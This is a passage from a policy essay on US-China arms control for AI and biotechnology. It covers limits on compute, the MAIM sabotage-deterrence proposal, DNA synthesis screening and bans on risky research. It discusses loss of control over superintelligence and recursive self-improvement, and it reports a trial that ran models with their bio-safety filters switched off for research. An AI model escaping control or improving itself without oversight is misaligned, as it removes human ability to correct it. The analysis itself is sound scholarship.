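Leaving the agreement openly is less dangerous to a rival than cheating in secret, since the rival can restart at the same time. But four months' notice offers little protection against a state that has been preparing for years. The end of the agreement could also be dangerous if the parties had kept adding chips. If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years, and companies could use all of it at once. Finke would therefore raise the limit in stages.

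### Objections and replies

A long halt would delay progress in medicine, education and science. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and that developers could still build specialised systems for tasks such as diagnosing disease or driving cars. They accept the remaining loss because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable. Many researchers think the danger is smaller. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, only 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI surpassed people at every task. The case for a halt of decades is much weaker for anyone who puts the risk below that level.

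Better algorithms would also weaken any limit on compute. They have cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. A developer could then train it in a week on 16 chips without needing anyone's permission.

This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so inspectors could interview many of the critical staff. But they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can last indefinitely. They would instead use monitoring to understand the newest AI and prepare defences before it spreads. This would be easier,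 because inspectors would need to watch only the largest projects, but it would not be enough if Scher and colleagues are right that some dangers, such as new biological weapons, have no adequate defence.

Critics also fear that the controls would concentrate power. Governments would track researchers and know where every large cluster was, and they might be able to switch the chips off remotely. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. That reply persuades only those who expect companies to build superintelligence and keep it under control. Baker and colleagues offer more practical safeguards, such as exempting small computers and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Neither answer addresses other countries, which would have to obey a council on which only the United States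 and China could vote.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Advocates of limits often compare AI chips to enriched uranium. Both are scarce and come from a few large plants, and inspectors can count them. Baker and colleagues adapted their list of checks from one used by the IAEA.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes, so the IAEA can use the same threshold for decades, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous model falls every year. Power stations can run on uranium that isn't enriched enough for a bomb, but the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables so that, with 2025 algorithms, they could run a model but not train one. Such chips are the closest equivalent to reactor fuel, but a new training method could make this restriction useless.

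Scher and colleagues' reasoning also implies that their agreement would have to work better than any arms control treaty ever has. They think a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, is widely regarded as a success even though four more countries have built nuclear weapons outside it.

Governments also agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons after seeing the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Finke notes that Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher. No AI incident has yet frightened leaders to a comparable degree.

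Scher and colleagues cite earlier treaties to show that states can accept inspections, declarations and limits, but acknowledge that this does not prove the same measures would work for AI. The comparison is sound as evidence that states can accept such measures, but much weaker as a reason to expect a limit on AI to last as long as the NPT has.

### Who wants limits and who refuses

Support for slowing AI comes mostly from outside government. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would prefer a slower pace, according to Finke, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for limits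 in a letter.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. The historian Niall Ferguson has called for détente, like that between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s, which eased tension without ending their rivalry. It would not require either side to stop building AI.

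The US and Chinese governments have both rejected slowing AI development. AP reported in September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Baker and colleagues describe how American technology lobbyists told Congress that strict safety rules would hand the American lead to China. China's government retreated from stricter proposals, while commentators there argued that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

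Each government may have refused because it expects the other to cheat on a pause, in which case better inspections could change its mind. If it refused because it doubts the danger or expects to win, inspections will make no difference. The public statements fit both explanations. Baker and colleagues think a terrorist attack that used AI, or a narrow escape from disaster, could change governments' views quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Inspectors would then need methods that engineers had already tested, but most of the technical ones do not yet exist in a form that rivals could trust.

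Scher and colleagues would start with steps that need less political will, such as measures to build confidence and make AI projects more transparent. The US-China dialogue could take up some of these without either government agreeing to slow down. For example, a shared method for counting chips would restrict no one, but negotiators would need it before they could agree on a limit.

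## Deterring an AI race by the threat of sabotage

Inspectors can enter a data centre only with the host government's consent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rival powers may restrain each other even without inspections, because each can sabotage the other's AI projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It is by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang.

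Proponents of deterrence by sabotage argue that a state that built and controlled a superintelligence could dominate every other state, while a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. Either prospect would make rivals fear for their survival, so they would disable the project before it was finished. A government that expected this would have less reason to start. The idea resembles preventive war, but with a narrower target.

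### From detection to attack

If the United States were ahead, Chinese intelligence would first have to notice a threatening project, using satellite pictures of data centres, stolen files and the movements of leading researchers. It would then have to judge whether the project could bring dominance or would merely serve customers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the danger sign should be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design the next generation without human help.

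China would then warn the United States to stop. If the United States carried on, China would begin with small, covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres and power supplies. To keep this from becoming a general war, each side would have learned beforehand what the other's steps meant, and both would have built their data centres far from cities.

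Detection may be the first part of this deterrence to fail. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that progress comes from better algorithms as well as from chips and buildings. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials, although the US government had been following Chinese AI for years. Arnold fears that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and prompt a needless attack. Or they might overlook a new model design until it was too late to act. Closer spying would reduce both risks, but the same spies could steal the technology, so the target could not tell whether its rival was monitoring its progress or trying to get ahead.

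*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that a recursion might finish before a rival could identify it and respond. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier warning sign if necessary. But even a slow recursion may have no clear beginning. AI systems already help with AI research, and their share of the work can grow gradually without ever giving Beijing an obvious moment to act.

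Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact red line. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The example shows that a vague threat can work, but it also counts against their scheme, because a Chinese cyberattack on American data centres could be the kind of attack that this threat is meant to deter. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, cite the same American policy as a reason for China not to launch such an attack.

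### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the usual term for the stalemate between nuclear powers with second-strike forces, but the two kinds of deterrence are less alike than their names suggest.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threat of AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | To devastate the attacker's country | To wreck the rival's AI project, and to go further if that fails |
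| When it would act | After an attack | Before the rival becomes dominant |
| How visible the trigger is | Satellites and radar can see a missile launch | AI improves gradually and partly in secret |
| Whether the victim can undo the damage | No | Often: it can restart training from a saved copy, though a destroyed data centre takes longer to replace |
| Whether the threat is believable beforehand | Mostly, because a country under nuclear attack has little left to lose | Doubtful, because the attacker would risk war over a danger it cannot yet prove |

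Timing matters most because, under MAIM, a government that is unsure what its rival is doing may lose the chance to act if it waits. With secure nuclear forces, it can wait and still retaliate later. Mazarr therefore says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear peace, which depended on neither side being able to strike first. He and two colleagues at RAND had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

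Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by pre-emption rather than retaliation, and think critics are wrong to judge it by nuclear standards. In their view, it has to hold for only some years, until states can build something more stable. They also think the expectation of sabotage deters a state whether or not it would know who attacked. This is true of the delay that sabotage causes, but they also say that early, limited attacks can warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and a victim that does not know who sent the warning cannot bargain with the sender.

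Proponents of this strategy compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's case shows that a state will bomb a rival's technology before it becomes a weapon. But it is a poor guide to what China or the United States would do to each other, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Even against Iran, the bombing of June 2025 did not end the dispute, and war followed within a year.

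### When the threat would be believable

An attacker has to weigh the chance that its rival will become dominant against the chance that sabotage will start a war. Let p be the chance that the rival's project would bring domination if nobody interfered, s the chance that an attack would stop it, and q the chance that the attack would lead to a major war. If domination and war are equally bad, attacking makes sense when:

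p·s > q, or p > q/s

Suppose a cyberattack has a 20 per cent chance of stopping a rival's AI project and a 2 per cent chance of starting a war. If p is the chance that the project, left alone, would cause a disaster as bad as the war, the attack is worthwhile once p passes 10 per cent. A missile strike with a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 20 per cent chance of starting a war is worthwhile only once p passes 40 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why weaker threats are believable early and stronger ones only when the danger is fairly plain.

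The defender can change this calculation by making its data centres harder to destroy. If the United States put them underground and cut the missiles' chance of success to 20 per cent, the threat would be believable only if p exceeded 100 per cent, which is impossible. Wildeford and Delaney describe such a policy, in which Washington would harden its projects, hide their progress and promise massive retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than a system of mutual sabotage without agreed rules.

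The RAND critics doubt that either country could do enough damage. Mazarr writes that neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, that the companies' security is lax, and that states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Both points can be true, because sabotage could probably slow a project badly, but stopping it for good would be much harder.

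MIRI makes the same distinction. It says Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably reached only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have affected. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly, and both carried on more slowly. If each side loses one month in three to sabotage, a project that needs a year of work takes 18 months, and the leader still finishes first. MIRI admits that the exercises are a small sample, but RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with game theory. In its model, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but if they choose only once, each does best by sabotaging the other.

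Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses about as much by stopping its project as by having a rival wreck it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. If superintelligence is worth 10 to a country and its project has a 20 per cent chance of surviving sabotage, racing is worth 2 on average and stopping is worth nothing.

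There are two ways to change that choice. The attacker could threaten something besides the project, such as the power grid. If the victim lost another 3 from such an attack, racing would be worth −0.4 and the country would do better to stop. But MIRI warns that such punishment carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. The other way is to make stopping worth more. If the rival agreed to stop too, and the resulting security was worth 3, the country would prefer that to the 2 it expects from racing.

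Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a country determined to race. The country would have to spend money protecting its projects, it might choose less dangerous research methods, and its refusal to talk would reveal its intentions. That may be better than an unrestrained race, but the countries would still be racing, and with more open hostility.

### Three claims and two conclusions

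Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will attack American AI projects, and delay them by at least six months.
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

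He thinks the first claim is about 70 per cent likely to be true. An AI that improved itself could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and an American system that escaped control would be no better for China than American domination. But China's nuclear deterrent might survive, and many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

The second claim is about 60 per cent likely to be true. China is unlikely to trust an American promise to respect its sovereignty, but it may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying. Beliefs about whether the winner would gain a lasting edge would matter a great deal. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports exercises in which participants who thought the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain such an edge wanted a more aggressive response, which would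 have meant bypassing the American government's normal procedures. Mazarr writes that most reports find no sense of approaching defeat among Chinese experts.

Delaney also puts the probability of the third claim at about 60 per cent. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and Washington could say it was retreating for its own safety reasons. But leaders might not want to look weak, or might think China was bluffing.

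Multiplying the three figures gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. Even if the first claim were certain, the result would be only 36 per cent. The estimate is Delaney's personal judgement. It may understate the chance of deterrence, because his second claim requires an attack, and a fully successful threat would restrain the United States without one. It may also overstate the chance of lasting restraint, because it counts a delay of six months, which would leave most of the danger in place.

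The three claims support the prediction that threats or attacks will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also conclude that governments should strengthen this arrangement because it is the safest path available. Someone could accept the prediction and still reject the advice. Suppose that, without a nuclear war, slowing the race would raise the chance of a safe superintelligence from 40 to 60 per cent, and that nuclear war would be as bad as failing to make superintelligence safe. If the threats bring a 25 per cent risk of nuclear war, the chance of a good outcome is 0.75 × 60, or 45 per cent, which is better than 40. If the risk of war passes one in three, the threats do more harm than good. As Delaney notes, whether the threats are worthwhile also depends on how much one values a future shared with China compared with one the United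 States dominates.

### Why sabotage would still need agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect threats alone to keep the peace. They want governments to discuss red lines, exchange information about data centres and make the steps of escalation clear, and they see deterrence as a basis for enforceable agreements. Sabotage would serve as the response to a violation, which is where many arms control agreements are weakest.

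MIRI argues that this plan is circular, because a state would threaten sabotage to make its rival accept inspections but would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect spies to be good enough at first, with inspectors taking over later. MIRI would rather move the red line to making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, which outsiders can observe. That would make the threat clearer, but it would also forbid much useful AI and bring the two governments close to negotiating the limits on compute that MIRI's researchers have already drafted.

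Delaney says people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity at AI companies, so that rivals can see what the companies are doing and stop it without missiles. But criminals or a third country might also use an opening left for Chinese intelligence. Inspections agreed by both governments would carry less of this risk.

Rules on escalation would also need to cover accidents. If a training run failed, engineers might not know whether the cause was an attack or their own mistake. Either government could ask the other through the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, but it would have little reason to believe a denial if each knew the other was preparing covert sabotage.

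Mazarr would drop the threats. He proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI, improve their intelligence gathering, avoid falling far behind, and above all make their societies and data centres harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first and would not restrict the pace of AI. This approach suits a world in which superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, because there would then be no single moment worth going to war over. If he is wrong, the promise not to attack would be very hard to keep. His plan also includes hiding and dispersing data centres, which would protect them from missiles but make a later limit on chips much harder to verify.

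### Drexler's coercive cooperation

In AI Prospects' *Coercive Cooperation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes instead that one power pressure another into an arrangement that would benefit both. He thinks advanced AI could design and build defensive weapons on a large enough scale, and with good enough verification, that neither side could conquer the other. Governments overlook this option because they do not know it is possible, their armed forces plan for victory, and they fear the other side would exploit any concession.

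The pressure would come mostly from the danger of the race itself, supported by ordinary diplomacy. Drexler borrows Schelling's distinction between a threat, which commits a government to a punishment it might prefer not to carry out, and a warning, which describes what it would do anyway. He prefers warnings because they are easier to believe and less provocative. The same distinction helps explain the dispute over MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja think frightened states would resort to sabotage anyway, so announcing it is a warning. Their critics think a state might well hold back when the time came, which makes the announcement a threat.

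Drexler illustrates the choice with rough payoffs:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 95 for each | −100, and 100 for the rival |
| Seek domination | 100, and −100 for the rival | Anything from −100 to 100 for each |

Drexler argues that informed governments that trusted each other would cooperate. But if a race gives each side an even chance of winning or losing, it is worth 0 on average, and the payoffs form a prisoners' dilemma. A side that seeks domination gets 100 instead of 95 if its rival cooperates, and 0 instead of −100 if its rival also seeks domination. His arrangement therefore depends on verification as much as any arms treaty does.

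Even a small chance of timely detection might remove the temptation to cheat. If a cheating state is caught in time with probability c, and both sides then return to a race worth 0 on average, cheating brings 100(1 − c). That is less than the 95 from complying once c exceeds 5 per cent. The threshold is this low because Drexler assumes that AI will create enough wealth for both sides to have nearly everything a winner could want. He concedes that the figures may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred territory. If a government valued victory at 200, a race would be worth 50 to it on average, and the chance of catching it would have to exceed 70 per cent. An issue such as Taiwan could push Beijing's valuation in that direction.

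Arms companies and intelligence agencies would have less reason to resist Drexler's plan than a halt to AI, because they would keep their budgets and turn to building defences and verification systems. But those defences do not exist, and inspectors would have to tell them apart from offensive weapons. Defensive software may be at least as hard to tell from offensive software as military AI is from civilian AI. Until someone can show both governments how to distinguish the two, a state that pressed its rival to disarm its offensive forces would probably seem to be seeking an advantage.

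## How biotechnology changes the bargain

A threat to destroy a data centre can only influence a government that has one, and nuclear deterrence assumes that the victim knows which country fired the missile. An engineered pathogen could come from a small group with no territory, or from a well-meaning laboratory that made a mistake, and a contagious one could spread to every country. Retaliation can't deter an accident. After an attack, it might hit the wrong country, because investigators could need months to establish where the outbreak began.

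Biotechnology gives rivals a stake in each other's competence as well as their restraint. If the United States fears both Chinese missiles and a virus escaping from a Chinese laboratory, it wants China to have fewer missiles and well-run laboratories, and it might even gain by helping to pay for the laboratories to be run well.

### The least careful participant

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order. A researcher sends a genetic sequence as text and receives the molecule by post. Many companies screen each order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is.

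Suppose ten companies sell synthetic DNA and nine of them screen orders perfectly. A malicious buyer who picks a company at random and gives up if it refuses will fail nine times in ten. If he can try each company in turn at no risk, he will eventually reach the tenth, and the other nine will only have delayed him. In that case, persuading the last company to screen does more good than persuading the first nine.

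Refusals can carry a risk for the buyer, however. Suppose each company that refuses also reports him, and the police catch him with probability c after each report. If he doesn't know which company is careless, he is equally likely to reach it at any point in the sequence, so the chance that he gets there before the police catch him is:

[1 − (1 − c)^10]/(10c)

With c at 0.2, he succeeds 45 per cent of the time, and with c at 0.5, 20 per cent. But if he knows which company is careless, he goes there first and nobody reports him. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that a criminal cannot easily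 tell which providers might let an order through. That secrecy makes it harder for one government to prove to another that its companies are careful, since full disclosure would also reveal the gaps.

Accidents work a little differently, because every laboratory adds to the danger. Suppose nine countries each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious laboratory escape in a given year and a tenth has a 10 per cent chance. The chance of at least one escape is about 18 per cent. Eliminating the risk in all nine careful countries would lower that to 10 per cent, while reducing the tenth country's risk to 1 per cent would lower it slightly more, to about 9.6 per cent.

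This gives governments a better incentive to cooperate than an arms race does. Suppose two countries each lose 1 by taking precautions and gain 5 if both take them, because an outbreak in either would reach the other. If both take precautions, each comes out 4 ahead, and a country that cheated would get 0, so neither has a reason to cheat. But a country that takes precautions alone loses 1, so it has no reason to take them if its partner doesn't. In Stein's terms, this is closer to coordination than to collaboration, provided each side believes the other will take precautions.

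Companies face stronger temptations. Gammack, an executive of a synthesis company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means refusing a sale. A competitor that skips it may win the business. This prisoners' dilemma explains why parts of the industry have asked Congress for regulation.

### What AI adds to the danger

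AI matters here mainly because it could increase the number of people able to do harm. Suppose one person in a million would release a dangerous pathogen if they could. If 10,000 people have the skills, the expected number who would do so is 0.01. If AI gave the same skills to a million people, the expected number would be 1. The added risk therefore depends largely on how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory, where knowing the theory may not be enough.

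*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published test, a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

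AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome measured. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success almost two times in three.

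Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups still rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

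Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The real task is harder than the trial, because the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people are getting better at using them. SecureBio, a research organisation, and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. That finding makes the warning look more important. Better models could correct bad advice more easily than they could supply missing manual skill, so part of the barrier may not last.

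The developers' own findings are more worrying, though they concern different people. During 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders can't fully check such judgements, but companies have commercial reasons to call their products safe, so their admissions of risk deserve more weight than their reassurances.

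An open letter of June 2026, reprinted in full in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), calls the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed" and says that AI now outperforms virologists with doctorates on technical questions in their own specialities. The trial shows that success on such questions can be a poor guide to what a beginner achieves in the laboratory. This evidence supports precautions that are cheap and would be worth having even if AI added little to the threat.

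### Screening without a treaty

Screening is the best developed of these precautions. The June letter asks Congress to make it compulsory and to require companies to keep records, so that investigators could trace an order that got through. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the signatories, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA.

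*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, later made screening a condition of federal funding, and revoked that requirement in 2025. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding must buy DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. Researchers who break the rules can lose funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect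 in October 2027.

Its main weakness is that it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and suppliers that serve only those customers have little reason to pay for screening. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would require all gene-synthesis providers to screen, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), and the House has a similar one. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills early in its next term.

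Biologists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only inside the United States and that synthesis is not the only thing that needs guarding. She would also spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help against any outbreak, natural or not.

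China has no compulsory national screening of DNA orders either. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA providers. Two of the largest, BGI and GenScript, belong to an industry group whose members promise to screen. ChinaTalk also reports that leading Chinese AI models match Western ones on tests of biological knowledge with dangerous uses but have weaker safeguards, and that anyone can download and alter many of them. If so, China has at least as much reason as the United States to screen DNA orders, because it has less control over what people ask the models.

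According to ChinaTalk, companies with about 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis capacity already screen orders voluntarily. Requiring all companies to screen would therefore cost the largest firms little and end the advantage that competitors gain by skipping the checks. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that foreign firms unwilling to comply would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA.

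Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on screening rules too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American conditions for market access could spread screening without international negotiations. This would probably work on large exporters, but a small company that sells only to local customers has no American sales to lose, so its own government would have to make it comply.

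### Dangerous experiments

In July 2026 the United States stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that could make a biological agent more harmful and have serious consequences for society. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* notes that the government moved away from a list of pathogens and now asks institutions to assess the risk of all their life sciences research. Studies that might fall under the ban can still receive funding after an independent body reviews them.

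Jay Bhattacharya, who directs the National Institutes of Health, explained the policy by arguing that some research is too risky to pursue at all and that everyone in biomedical research has to assess and report risks. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the newspaper article in which he wrote this. Scientists disagreed about the policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some who favour tighter rules feared that the vague wording would confuse researchers about what the government will support. A risk-based rule can cover dangers that nobody has listed yet, but two laboratories may read it differently, and two governments that adopted the same wording could end up with quite different limits.

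The policy also bans federally funded work with designated countries, institutions and people of concern. This may keep American money out of badly supervised laboratories. But it also reduces the contact through which American scientists learn how foreign laboratories are run, which may increase suspicion.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires approval or registration for biotechnology research that the government classes as medium or high risk. It also bars individuals from owning listed equipment and biological materials. The law covers both private and public research, whereas the American bans depend on federal money. But the American rules are more specific about what a supplier or laboratory has to do.

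| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for synthetic DNA | Federally funded researchers must use certified suppliers, fully from October 2027 | No compulsory national screening; some large companies screen voluntarily |
| Riskiest experiments | No federal funding | Approval or registration under the Biosecurity Law |
| Outbreak reporting | Left the World Health Organization in January 2026 | Must report possible international emergencies to the World Health Organization |
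| Mirror organisms | No federal funding to create them | Not named in the Biosecurity Law, which forbids biotechnology work that endangers public health |

### Reporting outbreaks

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the main system for warning countries about disease outbreaks. Its International Health Regulations require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Outbreaks can grow exponentially, so if cases double every three days, a ten-day delay means about ten times as many cases when other countries start to respond.

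The country that reports an outbreak is the first to suffer from the response. South Africa told the world about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. That may make the next government hesitate to report. Officials can also hide bad news from their superiors, as local officials in Wuhan did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. When a laboratory in Shanghai published the virus's genome without permission in January 2020, the authorities closed the laboratory for "rectification" the next day.

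Washington and Beijing could promise not to impose travel bans automatically on a country that reports an outbreak early, and could exchange samples directly. Neither measure needs inspectors, and both would make honest reporting less damaging to the country that does it. But the American withdrawal from the WHO removes the forum where the two countries' health officials used to meet most regularly.

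### Restraint on mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Known life builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each component. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout, and nobody has made one.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and its natural enemies might be unable to eat it, so it could spread largely unchecked. Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror cells themselves. The group thought this was at least a decade away and asked laboratories and funders not to pursue it unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They did not object to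 work on individual mirror molecules, which might make useful drugs.

Scientists discussed the warning about mirror organisms at a conference in Paris in June 2025, and the American policy of July 2026 gave it some force. Wain-Hobson notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that a footnote includes creating these organisms in the funding ban.

Mirror life is a nearly ideal case for early restraint. No army relies on it, no company sells it, and a country that released it would endanger itself, so the gain from cheating looks very small. But again, a single laboratory would be enough to create the danger, and the American rule does not cover privately funded research or work in other countries. China would give up almost nothing by announcing a similar rule, and the United States would not need to verify China's compliance to keep its own ban.

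### Rivalry over biotechnology

Medicine, farming and industry increasingly depend on biotechnology, so the US and Chinese governments both want to lead in it. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body set up by the US Congress, warned that China was moving towards dominance and recommended spending at least $15 billion over five years. National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026) reports that the commission considered the field critical to national defence as well as to health, farming, energy and industry. China published a five-year plan for its "bioeconomy" in 2022, and its leaders treat biomanufacturing as a future driver of growth.

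American politicians have since increasingly treated Chinese biotechnology as a military matter. An October 2026 bill would require the defence secretary to assess how adversaries use biotechnology for military purposes, including any development of biological agents (Bergeson & Campbell, *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology In U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology*, 2026). Two other bills would protect genetic data and biotechnology companies' infrastructure from hostile actors (National Law Review, *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*). The Chinese government has similar fears. It restricts foreigners' access to Chinese genetic data, and in 2023 its Ministry of State Security warned that such data could help an enemy design weapons against particular populations.

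The two aims conflict in the case of BGI. Americans are safer if BGI screens its orders well, but the Pentagon has listed BGI's genomics business as a Chinese military company since 2022, a designation BGI disputes. American officials who wanted to improve its screening would have to deal with a firm that other officials want to exclude.

Some measures can survive this competition because they barely slow anyone down. ChinaTalk argues that screening DNA orders would hardly affect who leads, because DNA takes days to order and a drug takes years to develop. Strict limits on experiments might not survive if a government that had given up certain work believed its rival was learning something valuable from it.

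### The quarrel over COVID-19

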